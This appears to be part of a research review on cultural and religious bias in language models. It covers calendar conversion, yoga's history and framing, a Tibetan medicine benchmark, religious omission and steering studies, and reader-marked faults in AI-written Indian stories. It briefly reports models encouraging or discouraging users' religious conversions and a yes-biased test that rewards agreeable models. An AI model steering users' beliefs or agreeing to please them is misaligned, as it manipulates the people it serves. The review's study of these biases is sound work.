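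The six models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 34.5 per cent. Four of them did better on festivals than on ordinary dates, probably because web pages often mention festival dates. They did much worse on future dates than on past ones, and worse when converting into the Gregorian calendar than out of it. Both weaknesses affect common questions such as when the Mid-Autumn Festival falls next year. The average may be too high, because "yes" was the correct answer to every yes-or-no question, so a model that tended to agree would score higher.

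OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, reached 59 per cent accuracy. Letting GPT-4o search the web barely helped, but its accuracy rose to 95 per cent when Miao, Fu and Wei had it write a short program that called a date converter. The same converter had produced the answer key, so this score mainly reflects how reliably the model used the tool. Still, the problem has a simple fix, and current assistants that can run code should make far fewer of these mistakes.

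*Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) found a similar weakness with Japan's calendar, which numbers years by imperial era. Leading models and those built for Japanese could do basic conversions, but most models struggled with harder tasks.

A converter can still hide regional differences in a festival if it gives one date for everyone. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about Islam that calculates dates by fixed rules. The system shows a notice with each date that the actual day depends on local moon sightings and may vary by region. An assistant could add a similar note about Deepavali in the South, or ask where the user plans to celebrate.

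## Yoga and traditional medicine, and whose concepts explain them

Unlike a question about the date of Diwali, the question of why slow breathing is calming calls for an explanation, and there is more than one kind. A physiologist would talk about heart rate and the nervous system, while a teacher of hatha yoga might talk about prana, a vital force that breathing exercises aim to control. An assistant that gives either answer has adopted a framework of explanation, a set of concepts that determines what counts as a cause.

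*Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) argues that models favour the dominant scientific frameworks of institutions in the Global North, and calls the resulting distortion "epistemic bias". The paper does not measure this bias, and favouring science is often right. We need physiology, not a medieval text, to determine whether slow breathing lowers blood pressure. But if someone asks what hatha yoga teaches about breathing, a reply that explains prana as oxygen is wrong, even if its physiology is correct.

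### From meditation seats to sun salutations

The oldest texts on yoga contain very little about exercise. The Bhagavad Gita, which is about 2,000 years old, describes a yogi who sits alone and motionless with his thoughts under control. The Yoga Sutras of Patanjali, from around the year 400, teach mastery of the mind and mention posture only briefly, as a seat for meditation. In CU Boulder's *Balancing yoga traditions with modern wellness requires flexibility*, the religious-studies scholar Loriliai Biernacki describes yoga's early goal as something like enlightenment and dates the emphasis on varied bodily postures to about the 12th century.

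That emphasis belongs to hatha yoga, which developed from the 11th century. It combined a fairly small number of postures with breath control and cleansing techniques to preserve and channel the vital force. Its practitioners sought liberation, and some also wanted magical powers or immortality. By the 19th century many Indians and Europeans despised the ascetics who practised it. Swami Vivekananda, who brought yoga to Western audiences in the 1890s, left the postures out.

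The posture class that most people now call yoga took shape in India from the 1920s. Teachers such as Yogendra and Kuvalayananda presented yoga as a medical subject, and in the 1930s Krishnamacharya taught vigorous, flowing sequences in Mysore. In his 2010 book *Yoga Body*, the historian Mark Singleton argued that this new form largely broke with hatha yoga. It had different goals and gave postures unprecedented importance. It also borrowed from European gymnastics, and Indian nationalists encouraged it to present an image of health and strength.

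Most scholars have accepted the core of this argument, but it has had serious critics. The Sanskrit scholar James Mallinson replied in 2011 with medieval sources that describe postures other than sitting, starting with the peacock pose in a 10th-century text. Others objected that Singleton relied heavily on 19th-century European observers, who may have misjudged what they saw, and that people may have practised postures that nobody wrote down. The historian Jared Farmer thought the book overlooked American influences.

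Mallinson and Singleton later worked together on *Roots of Yoga* (2017), a collection of translations that documents many medieval non-seated postures, though very few are standing poses like the tree pose. Singleton has also said that critics misread him as claiming that postures were a recent invention, and that he prefers to speak of adaptation. The remaining disagreement is therefore narrower than whether postures are ancient or modern, since some are medieval but the sun salutation and many standing poses have no known source in the medieval texts.

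### Exercise, religion or national heritage

People who accept the same history still disagree about what yoga is. The Hindu American campaign "Take Back Yoga", which began in 2010, objected that studios were selling a Hindu discipline without crediting Hinduism. The campaign has a good case. The Gita is a Hindu scripture, Patanjali's system is one of the classical schools of Hindu philosophy, and many studios use the syllable Om and images of Hindu gods while telling customers that yoga isn't religious. The objection doesn't depend on how old the postures are, so Singleton's history can't refute it.

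The scholar Andrea Jain replies that the claim of Hindu ownership ignores how much yoga has changed. Buddhists and Jains also developed yogic disciplines, and modern yoga draws on gymnastics as well as hatha yoga. Her objection is stronger against the idea that studios have corrupted one authentic yoga than against a request to acknowledge yoga's Hindu roots. Some conservative Christians agree that yoga is Hindu and object to it in schools for that reason.

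The Indian government promotes yoga as national heritage, most visibly through the International Day of Yoga, first held in 2015. In *What does Yoga Mean to Indians Today?*, Clarke writes that the Indian state seeks a cultural monopoly on the name of yoga, but also that many people, practices and places have shaped the tradition. Calling yoga Indian is also different from calling it Hindu, since an Indian Muslim or Christian could take pride in it as part of the country's heritage and still reject the view that it belongs to Hinduism.

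The argument over cultural appropriation is about who profits and who gets respect. Some teachers of South Asian heritage say that wealthy white society has "colonised" yoga and priced others out. The scholar Shreena Gandhi and the campaigner Lillie Wolff want white practitioners to continue, but to learn how yoga's history in the West is connected with colonialism. But the scholar Neil Dalal points out that calling yoga corrupted assumes there was a pure original, and historians have not found one. Indians have also adopted Western forms of yoga. Biernacki sees a mixture of appropriation and homage, which depends on how each studio behaves.

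### Taking sides in four sentences

The following answer to "What is yoga?" is constructed for illustration, and no model wrote it:

> Yoga is a 5,000-year-old Indian practice that unites body, mind and spirit. Ancient sages developed its postures to balance the flow of energy in the body. Yoga is not a religion, so people of any faith can practise it. Regular practice reduces stress and improves flexibility.

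The first three sentences take sides without any sign that there are sides to take:

| Wording | What it assumes | A version that attributes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "5,000-year-old" | That a seated figure on a seal from about 2500 BCE is a yogi, though no readable text explains it | "Some people trace yoga to a seal from about 2500 BCE, but the texts that teach it are more than a thousand years younger." |
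| "unites body, mind and spirit" | That yoga means union, a popular translation that fits some schools better than others | "Many teachers translate yoga as 'union'; Patanjali describes it as stilling the mind." |
| "Ancient sages developed its postures" | That Singleton is wrong about most modern postures | "Medieval texts describe some postures, and historians trace many others to the 20th century." |
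| "to balance the flow of energy" | That prana exists | "Hatha yoga texts teach control of prana, a vital force." |
| "Yoga is not a religion" | That the campaigners for Hindu origins are wrong | "Many studios teach yoga as non-religious, while some Hindus regard it as part of their religion." |

The fourth sentence is different because researchers can test whether yoga reduces stress. It needs evidence more than attribution, and it should specify what improves. The CU Boulder article, for example, states that research supports yoga's benefits for conditions from depression to cancer, without separating relief of symptoms from treatment of the disease. Because stress reduction is the only reason given for doing yoga, the fourth sentence also makes health the purpose of the practice, which Patanjali would not have recognised.

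Attribution can also go too far. A reply that presented "the sun salutation is ancient" and "the sun salutation is modern" as equally good opinions would misrepresent the evidence. Whether yoga is a religion, however, depends partly on what a person counts as religion, so historical evidence alone cannot settle it. A good answer would report the history as confidently as historians do and attribute claims about ownership and meaning to the people who make them.

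### What models know about yoga

No published study appears to measure how models frame yoga, or how often they write answers like the constructed one. The closest evidence is about what models know. *ParamBench* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,275 multiple-choice questions in Hindi on 21 subjects, mainly from a national exam that qualifies Indian graduates for doctoral study and university teaching. It tested 16 models with downloadable weights.

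Yoga had the fewest questions of any subject, at 330. Gemma 3 27B did best with 63.1 per cent, one question ahead of Llama 3.3 70B at 62.8 per cent. Two models with eight billion parameters got about 38 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Yoga was one of the easier subjects. Gemma averaged 56.4 per cent overall and scored 33 to 37 per cent on the four music subjects.

The researchers did not test the much larger assistants that most people use now, so these scores are weak evidence of how those assistants would perform. The exam papers and answer keys were also on public websites, so some models' training data may have included them.

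More importantly, knowledge scores don't measure framing. A model could answer all 330 questions correctly and still tell a beginner that ancient sages invented the sun salutation. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so they don't test whether a model would mention Hinduism, or whether it would present prana as a fact or as a belief. The answer key also reflects what examiners for an Indian government agency consider correct.

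*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), a benchmark on when models should treat groups differently, includes questions on cultural appropriation. It names yoga as a contested example and outlines both sides, but its questions cover only cases the paper treats as clear, in which a dominant group's borrowing causes a specific harm. This makes the questions easier to score, though a good result would not show whether a model can describe a dispute in which both sides have a point.

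Research on Ayurveda, India's classical system of medicine, has also focused on knowledge. Gorugantu, Nauman and colleagues (2025) state in *AyurParam* that mainstream models fail to interpret or apply Ayurvedic knowledge accurately. They trained a small model on classical texts and clinical guidance, and it outscored every open model of similar size on an Ayurveda benchmark.

Someone still has to choose a specialised model's framework. In *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, Brown (2026) reports that the sociologist Christopher Helland, discussing chatbots for a single faith, asks whether a group that trains a model to represent its beliefs shapes how users interpret the tradition. A model for Ayurveda could have the same effect, since its developers decide which texts and clinics count as authoritative.

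### Tibetan medicine in other systems' terms

Tibetan medicine is the only tradition for which researchers have directly measured which framework models use. Its physicians explain illness as an imbalance among three humours (*rlung*, *tripa* and *beken*) and treat it with diet, changes in behaviour, medicines and external therapies. *TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep to this system or replace it with biomedicine or traditional Chinese medicine.

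The Tibetan medicine benchmark has 4,719 questions about 467 diseases. Of these, 3,289 are multiple-choice, with one answer that is correct in Tibetan medicine and three wrong ones. One wrong answer misuses Tibetan concepts, one is what a doctor of Chinese medicine would say, and one is what a biomedical doctor would say. For the last two, a Tibetan medicine expert described each case in neutral terms, and three doctors from each of the other systems answered it without seeing the Tibetan answer.

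| Model | Correct with no example | Correct after one example | Direction of outside errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60.55% | 64.27% | Roughly balanced |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.89% | 65.90% | Chinese medicine |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.10% | 65.47% | Biomedicine |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.11% | 57.47% | Chinese medicine, the strongest lean |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.50% | 43.98% | Chinese medicine |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.61% | 45.22% | Biomedicine, the strongest lean |

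When given no example, the models scored 62 to 91 per cent on questions about lifestyle but only 31 to 50 per cent on diagnosing diseases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that treatment advice resembles that of other medical systems, whereas diagnosis depends on Tibetan medicine's own concepts.

The questions were in Tibetan, which complicates this explanation, because a model that can define *beken* may still misinterpret the question. Claude also wrote weaker Tibetan than the other models, so language probably accounts for part of its low score. The researchers did not ask the same questions in English or Chinese, which would have separated errors about the concepts from errors in reading Tibetan.

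### How much the errors drift

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' errors drift systematically towards outside systems. Their main measure is the logarithm of the ratio of outside errors to Tibetan ones, and they treat any value above zero as drift. But two of the three wrong options come from outside, so a model that chose among them at random would make, on average, twice as many outside errors as Tibetan ones. With natural logarithms, the usual choice for such measures, that would give a value of 0.69 without any drift.

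Claude had the highest value, 0.91, which means about 71 per cent of its errors were outside ones. The lowest values were near 0.48, or about 62 per cent. Both are close to what random errors would produce, so this measure provides little evidence of a general drift.

Two follow-up tests provide better evidence. Both used only treatment questions that a model had already answered correctly. In one test, each question was clearly about Tibetan medicine and offered three treatments for the same disease, each correct in its own medical system. Four of the models chose the Tibetan treatment 72 to 85 per cent of the time, while Claude chose it 58 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 50 per cent.

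The researchers' expectation of nearly 100 per cent is too strict because some of the earlier correct answers were lucky guesses. Claude and DeepSeek had each scored about 44 per cent on these kinds of questions, so they had probably guessed around two in five of their correct answers. If they guessed again on those questions, this time among three options, they would choose the Tibetan answer about 71 per cent of the time overall. Both models scored well below 71 per cent, and the gap from that figure is a fairer estimate of their drift.

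In the other test, the researchers replaced the option from each model's favoured outside system with one that was wrong even within that system. Five of the models chose the wrong option in fewer than 12 per cent of cases. DeepSeek chose the wrong Chinese treatment in 40.5 per cent of cases and the correct Tibetan one in 24 per cent. A preference for Chinese medicine alone does not easily explain this, since DeepSeek chose the Tibetan answer twice as often when the Chinese option was correct.

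For written answers, GPT-5.4, acting as judge, gave most models 0.83 to 0.89 out of 1 for the quality of their Tibetan, but only 0.20 to 0.50 for accuracy, completeness and the other measures of content. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested and had drafted the reference answers, though experts checked them. The human experts also agreed only moderately with one another. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that readers can't judge a reply's medical content by its fluency.

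The benchmark measures whether a model can report what Tibetan medicine teaches, not whether its treatments work. A sick person who asks what to do may be better off with the biomedical answer. The benchmark's correct answers come from the *Four Tantras*, the foundational text of Tibetan medicine, and its list of diseases follows a Chinese national standard from 2025. Physicians also practise Tibetan medicine in Bhutan, Nepal, India and Mongolia, and some might dispute answers that the benchmark marks as correct.

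### Whether models are secular by default

A model that explains yoga only as exercise might be showing a broader tendency to leave religion out. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested for this tendency in everyday advice. They asked 27 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 150 questions. Typical questions were "How to practice forgiveness?" and "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" On average, 8.4 per cent of replies mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader.

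That figure doesn't measure how often models mention religion in general, because the researchers selected questions in a way that guaranteed a wide gap. They started with 343 questions and surveyed 1,125 Americans, who typically answered that religion would "maybe" come up in a reply. They then kept the 150 questions on which people and models differed most. One was "How old is the universe?", for which an answer of 13.8 billion years counted as omitting religion.

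The paper is also inconsistent about where the gap is widest. Its abstract lists grief among the subjects on which models seldom mention religion, but its results section lists grief among those with higher rates. The broad finding that models rarely mention religion when people ask for personal advice without raising it themselves is more reliable.

Meditation raises the same dispute as yoga when replies are scored. Wingate and colleagues list meditation as a religious practice, so a reply that recommends it should get full credit. Yet they also complain that models suggest meditation instead of prayer, and this complaint treats meditation as a secular substitute. A Buddhist nun and the designer of a relaxation app would classify meditation differently, so the score depends on whose definition the judge applies.

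Leaving religion out is different from steering people away from it. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with a simulated user who had followed one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. The test covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 positions, including Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh, atheist and agnostic. GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

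Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism* reported on related results from 14 models, which endorsed agnosticism most often, at 70 per cent, against 61 per cent for Catholicism. These rates count only support for joining. Israelsen and colleagues also subtracted support for leaving, and by that measure agnosticism, atheism and Jehovah's Witnesses ranked near the bottom, while Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism ranked highest. On average, the models encouraged people who wanted to become agnostic, but gave more encouragement to agnostics who wanted to move to another position. The headline therefore doesn't establish that models promote unbelief.

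The models' treatment of Hinduism and Buddhism was close to balanced on average, but for Buddhism it differed sharply between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it, while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models disfavoured it. In one reply, Gemini called a move from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". The reply explains Hinduism in Bahá'í terms, though it sounds generous to both religions. Bahá'ís regard their faith as building on earlier religions, but many Hindus would not accept that theirs is an earlier stage of something else.

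### Separate standards for the spiritual

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) examined how six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, treat spiritual and scientific claims. When asked to rate their own confidence on a seven-point scale, the models gave religious beliefs an average of 2.1 to 3.4 and scientific ones 5.5 to 6.1. People in the study rated religious beliefs at 5.4, but they were rating beliefs they held, so the comparison doesn't show that models are more sceptical than the general public.

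Another of Guan's tests used impressive-sounding nonsense, attributed either to a scientist or to a spiritual leader. People gave the scientist more credit, by 0.64 points. The models gave the spiritual leader more credit in ten of 12 conditions and rated both about the same in the other two. When Guan rewrote the nonsense in the vocabulary of physics, the models gave the scientist more credit in ten conditions. The models usually gave more credit to the speaker whose role matched the vocabulary, but the test used only two statements of each kind, so it can't show how general this pattern is.

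This pattern is not consistently secular or religious. If it extends to yoga, a model would answer a question about chakras (the body's energy centres in some yogic traditions) as a yogi would, and a question about back pain as a physiotherapist would. Each reply might be accurate within its framework, but neither would mention the other framework.

In a third test, two villagers forecast a river's level, one far more accurately than the other. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster more credit for explanations of other events, such as a fever, if the explanation named a natural cause, but hardly any more if it named a spirit. All six gave the forecaster less credit, even for explanations that named natural causes, if the forecasts supposedly came from a river spirit. For two models, a forecaster who relied on intuition lost about as much credit, so the lack of a method that anyone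 could check may matter more than the spirit. A traditional healer with good results and a spiritual explanation might be treated the same way, though Guan did not test this.

### Religious views in Asia

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions from Pew surveys in 12 Asian countries and territories, comparing the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it. GPT-4o-mini's similarity to public opinion was 95.2 per cent on non-religious questions and 90.2 per cent on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 94.6 and 89.9 per cent. The researchers conclude that models consistently fail to represent religious views.

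Their more detailed figures don't support such a strong conclusion. The scores for "non-religious" questions are identical to those for questions about politics and government, the category with the best match. Compared with religious questions, GPT-4o-mini did worse on demographic questions (88.8 per cent), and Gemini did slightly worse on the remaining non-religious questions (89.5 per cent). Religion made little difference on two other measures of the gap between models and people. Both models are also well behind current ones.

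Asking in a local language helped in some cases. When the researchers questioned the model Gemma 3 in Sinhala instead of English, one measure of its distance from Sri Lankan opinion fell from 0.47 to 0.32 (0 is a perfect match). A second measure fell only from 0.49 to 0.47.

A model can also match a national average well while misrepresenting smaller groups. In a separate test on Indian religious identities, GPT-4o-mini tended to treat negative descriptions of Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis as more plausible than positive ones, and did the reverse for Hindus, Sikhs and Sufis.

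Surveys show which opinions a model reproduces, but not how it explains a religion to a believer. For *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Hindus in Bangladesh about such explanations. One man had noticed that assistants usually explain Hinduism through stories about gods with human forms, and seldom through Advaita, the philosophy in which the self and ultimate reality are one. He objected that a newcomer would take the stories for the whole religion, though he did not consider them wrong.

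Another participant asked about caste and got what he called a textbook answer, that caste is "based on qualities and duties". Some Hindu texts and thinkers explain it that way, but he said people in Bangladesh don't experience it that way. The assistant had answered a question about society with an idealised religious theory. It deferred too much to a traditional framework, which is the opposite of replacing Tibetan medicine with biomedicine.

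Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common these faults are, and Das and colleagues relied on participants' accounts of systems they had used rather than testing the systems themselves. The interviews are more useful for identifying faults that a benchmark might miss. One woman pointed out that a Sanskrit word can have several layers of meaning, and AI often chooses one and presents it as definitive. "Yoga" is such a word. The Gita alone defines it both as evenness of mind and as skill in action.

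## Errors in longer writing and knowledge left unused

A model that explains Diwali in 150 words can leave out details it might get wrong. A 1,000-word story about a family celebrating it needs food, clothes, music, a setting and the right word for an aunt, all from the same place. The model also has to present each detail as part of the scene, without hedges such as "in some regions". Stories therefore reveal mistakes that short answers can avoid. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) studied these mistakes by asking people across India to read stories set in places they knew.

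### Seven kinds of fault

To find out what readers object to, the researchers first had 24 people at an Indian academic institution read stories that GPT-4 had written in English about festivals, weddings, childhood or daily life in the readers' home regions. Nine discussed the stories in groups of three people from neighbouring regions, and the other 15 marked up stories on their own. The researchers sorted the comments under 18 labels, then merged these into seven categories.

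| Category | Detail in a story | Reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a *mundavalya*, a piece of Maharashtrian jewellery | Only the bride and groom wear it |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for one wedding | "How rich is the person?" |
| Cliché | Filter coffee is "a staple in every South Indian household" | Many people there prefer tea |
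| Oversimplification | A wedding in Kolkata has *rangoli*, a general Indian word for decorative floor art | The Bengali art is *alpana* |
| Factual error | A boy rides a camel into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur | There is no desert at the city's edge |
| Linguistic error | The narrator calls an aunt *phuphaji* | The word means a father's sister's husband |
| Logical error | The priest at a temple is Father Thomas | A priest with that name would be in a church |

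Oversimplification is close to flattening, and cultural inaccuracies and factual errors are both misstatements. Romanticising has no category of its own. The definition of clichés includes "romanticized tropes", but the researchers classify the decorated streets of Pune as an unlikely scenario, even though they also consider them romanticised.

### 540 stories and six models

For the main study, Bhagat and colleagues hired 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages. Each read five stories, some in English and some in their native language, which was one of 13 Indian languages. Six models wrote the stories from 12 prompts about everyday objects, heroes, rituals and values. The annotators marked 2,925 passages in the 540 stories, an average of 5.42 per story, and found at least one fault in 88 per cent of the stories. They also rated how relatable each story was.

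GPT-4.1 then counted the culture-specific items in each story, meaning words for things particular to a culture, such as dishes, garments and rituals.

| Model | Marked passages per story | Culture-specific items per story | Share of items misdescribed | Relatability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
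| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama had the fewest marked passages, but its stories had only about half as many culture-specific items as Gemini's, which left fewer chances for error. Bhagat and colleagues describe two ways to fail, by writing something generic or by filling a story with wrong details. Gemini's results suggest that a model can largely avoid both, since its stories had the most culture-specific items and the second-fewest marked passages. Aya, which its developers designed to be multilingual and multicultural, did worst on three of the four measures.

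The share of misdescribed items probably includes many language mistakes. The researchers had GPT-4.1 pick out one item from every marked passage, and their instructions allowed for wrong spellings. Dividing the marked passages per story by the items per story gives almost the same share, from 4.5 per cent for Gemini to 11.2 per cent for Aya.

Stories with more faults got lower relatability ratings, but the correlation was weak (−0.27). A story could contain several mistakes and still feel familiar.

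### Indian languages and small towns

Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56 per cent more marked passages than stories in English. Stories in nine languages with less training text, such as Telugu, Marathi and Urdu, had four times as many as those in English. The researchers conclude that models misrepresent culture more in Indian languages, but linguistic errors accounted for most of the increase. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the first four languages and 0.4 in the other nine, which the researchers attribute to the smaller number of culture-specific items.

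Town size is better evidence of gaps in cultural knowledge. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had a median of one more marked passage than stories set in cities of over a million. Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors increased the most. Aya was the only model that didn't follow the pattern.

The effect is small. In a random pair of one small-town story and one big-city story, the small-town story is 21 percentage points more likely to have more faults than to have fewer. The test also treats all the stories as independent, although each annotator read five stories about the same place. The comparison is effectively between 38 annotators from small places and 38 from large cities.

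### What the 88 per cent includes

The 88 per cent figure includes spelling mistakes and holes in the plot, so it isn't the share of stories that get Indian culture wrong. It also includes passages that aren't mistakes. The annotators' guidelines described clichés, unlikely scenarios and oversimplifications as "not necessarily errors", and annotators could also comment on anything "weird or out-of-place".

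The average of 0.8 cultural inaccuracies per English story allows a rough estimate for that category alone. If these faults fell at random across the stories, the share of English stories with at least one would be

$$1 - e^{-0.8} \approx 0.55$$

The true share is lower if faults cluster in certain stories, as they seem to. The stories average 5.42 faults of all kinds per story, so if faults were spread at random, only two or three of the 540 stories would have none, but about 65 had none. Differences between languages probably explain some of this clustering.

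Each story had only one annotator, so the data can't show whether a second reader would have agreed. Some of the objections are debatable. One annotator objected to a silver tray of temple offerings because people rarely take valuable silver to a crowded temple, but the writer might have meant the colour. Another pointed out that the dress for Gujarati dance is a *chaniya choli*, not a *lehenga*, and suggested writing "vibrant traditional dress" instead, which corrects the error but oversimplifies the description.

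Strict annotators could also distort comparisons between languages. Every significant difference in factual and logical errors that the paper lists between individual languages involves Tamil, which had more of these errors than English or Marathi. Each language had about eight annotators on average, so a few strict Tamil annotators could account for these differences.

Some of the prompts also made these faults more likely. In one, a tourist visits a family and learns from "unfamiliar traditions", so the outsider's viewpoint comes from the researchers. In another, elders propose a solution based on belief or tradition while others suggest "a modern, logical method". Wan and colleagues criticised the same contrast between tradition and modernity in models' interviews. In a third, someone returns to their home town for a festival after many years, which is close to the plot that Rettberg and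 Wigers found GPT-4o-mini using for nearly every country. Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed prompts might change the results.

### How human writers compare

The study also has no stories by human authors, so it can't show how many passages the same annotators would have marked in an Indian writer's work. *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025) compares stories by models and humans in Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of Indonesia. In each language, two native speakers rated 50 five-sentence stories from each model and 50 by human writers.

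The raters judged all the human stories correct, compared with 80 to 96 per cent of those by GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, about 55 per cent of Llama 3.1's and none of Mixtral's. The comparison somewhat favours the human writers, because colleagues had already checked the human stories and discarded ambiguous ones. But it suggests that the faults found in the models' stories aren't only due to the raters reading strictly.

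The best models did about as well as people on cultural relevance. In Javanese, both raters considered 66 per cent of the human stories culturally relevant, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 74 per cent for Claude. Javanese writers evidently don't put something recognisably Javanese in every story, so a generic story doesn't always mean that a model lacks knowledge of the culture.

### Stories for five African communities

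In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote 199 short stories about everyday life with diabetes, including food and exercise, and an image generator illustrated them. Nineteen readers marked both what fitted their culture and what didn't. They came from the Hausa of Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana community of Mozambique.

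Readers judged 14 per cent of the text passages they marked, and 26 per cent of the image parts, "not connected" to their culture. Each person read about 40 stories. In a typical reading, they marked 11 text passages that fitted their culture and fewer than two that didn't. This looks much better than the Indian result, but the stories were shorter and the models had received a detailed profile of the main character.

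Some of the errors are hard to attribute to strict readers. Sadza, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in stories for three communities outside Zimbabwe. One story described *umxhentso*, an AmaXhosa dance, as food. The stories for Mozambique were in fluent Portuguese, but one reader noticed that the grammar was typical of Brazil.

Readers also complained that stories lacked cultural detail. An AmaXhosa reader called one story something "anybody from any culture could narrate". The Indian study would tend to miss such omissions because its annotators highlighted passages, and a missing detail can't be highlighted. This may partly explain Llama's low count.

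Several people read each story, so Ochieng and colleagues could measure how closely readers agreed on its overall score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the Hausa readers reached 0.81, three other groups reached 0.60 to 0.63, and the Xichangana readers reached 0.33. All of them had first practised on 20 stories and discussed their disagreements. A single reader's score can therefore be fairly reliable in one community and much less so in another.

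### Local words in a shared story

A story can describe a country's food accurately and still have a plot that could happen anywhere. Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, 2026) asked five models to write English stories on 125 topics, such as honesty, for children of 193 nationalities. They trained a classifier to identify the nationality from the story, then hid the words most closely associated with each country.

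The classifier was almost always right on GPT-4o-mini's stories at first, but it did no better than chance once the researchers hid the top 11 per cent of the vocabulary. For the other models, reducing it to chance took hiding between 9 and 17 per cent.

Many of the remaining phrases recurred across countries. "There lived a young boy named" appeared in stories for all 193 countries, followed by Timmy for the United States, Arjun for India and Liwei for China. Schools had names like Maplewood in Canada and Sakura in Japan, and one in South Korea was named Hanbok, which is a style of dress.

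The percentages understate the local vocabulary because they are shares of all the different words in the stories for all 193 countries, and the stories for any one country use only some of these. With the local words removed, two GPT-4o-mini stories on the same topic for different countries shared only about 2.1 per cent of their four-word sequences. Two stories for the same country shared only 2.5 per cent, so nationality made little difference to the rest of the wording.

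This method compares wording, so it can't show directly whether the plots were the same. Rettberg and Wigers read many of their stories closely and found a recurring plot. Some Indian stories began differently, with a character who wants to leave the village for an education, but in many of these the character eventually comes back.

### Right answers about wrong details

Bhagat and colleagues also tested whether models make mistakes in stories because they lack the relevant knowledge. They had a GPT model turn the marked passages into standalone questions. For example, one annotator objected to pakhala, a fermented rice dish, at a wedding in Odisha. The resulting question was which of three local dishes is typically not served at wedding feasts. After 61 people checked and corrected the questions, 1,683 remained, 568 in English and the rest in 13 Indian languages.

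On average, the six models correctly answered 76.9 per cent of the English questions and 59.8 per cent of the Indian-language ones. The scores were almost the same on questions based on each model's own errors, at about 76 and 60 per cent. In English, then, a model could usually answer correctly when asked about a detail it had got wrong in a story.

Guessing explains little of this. More than half of the questions needed a one-word answer, and if each multiple-choice question had three options, guessing would yield a score of only about 17 per cent in English. The gap between languages is harder to interpret, because the English and Indian-language questions came from different stories and may have differed in difficulty.

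However, a question also draws attention to the detail that went wrong. The one about pakhala reveals that one of the three dishes doesn't belong at a wedding, and a model writing a story gets no such warning. The questions also cover fewer than three in five of the marked passages, and people who checked the same question agreed on their verdict of its answer only 82 per cent of the time.

Missing knowledge may still explain some faults, especially in Gemini, the strongest model. It scored 86.3 per cent on all the English questions but 78.0 per cent on those about its own mistakes. Bhagat and colleagues suggest that these questions were harder.

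A correct short answer may also overstate what a model knows. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 296 four-option questions about the Igbo people of southern Nigeria, then repeated 59 of them without options and asked for explanations of two to four sentences. In English, Llama 3.3 70B and AfriqueQwen 14B picked the right option at least 99 per cent of the time. But when native speakers scored the open answers, most models showed a severe lack of accurate and detailed cultural knowledge, even in English.

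Uzor and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns rather than drawing on an understanding of Igbo culture. Some of the wrong options described Western customs or generalised about Africa, so a model could have ruled them out without knowing the right answer. But explaining a custom is harder than recognising it, so the gap between the two reflects more than guessing. The Indian questions are less open to guessing by elimination because most of them offered no options, though a correct one-word answer doesn't show that a model can write a convincing wedding scene.

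Research on translation provides more direct evidence of unused knowledge. In one example from *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), a model chose the correct meaning of a culture-specific item and then mistranslated it. In a preliminary experiment in the same paper, models first had to list the culture-specific items in a sentence, with explanations and suggested translations, and then translate the sentence. The translations became more accurate in context and better adapted to the culture. Because the models wrote the lists themselves, the improvement didn't depend on new facts from outside. Similarly, Miao and colleagues found that models made better use of clues about a user's country when told to work out the user's background first.

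## How training produces the defaults

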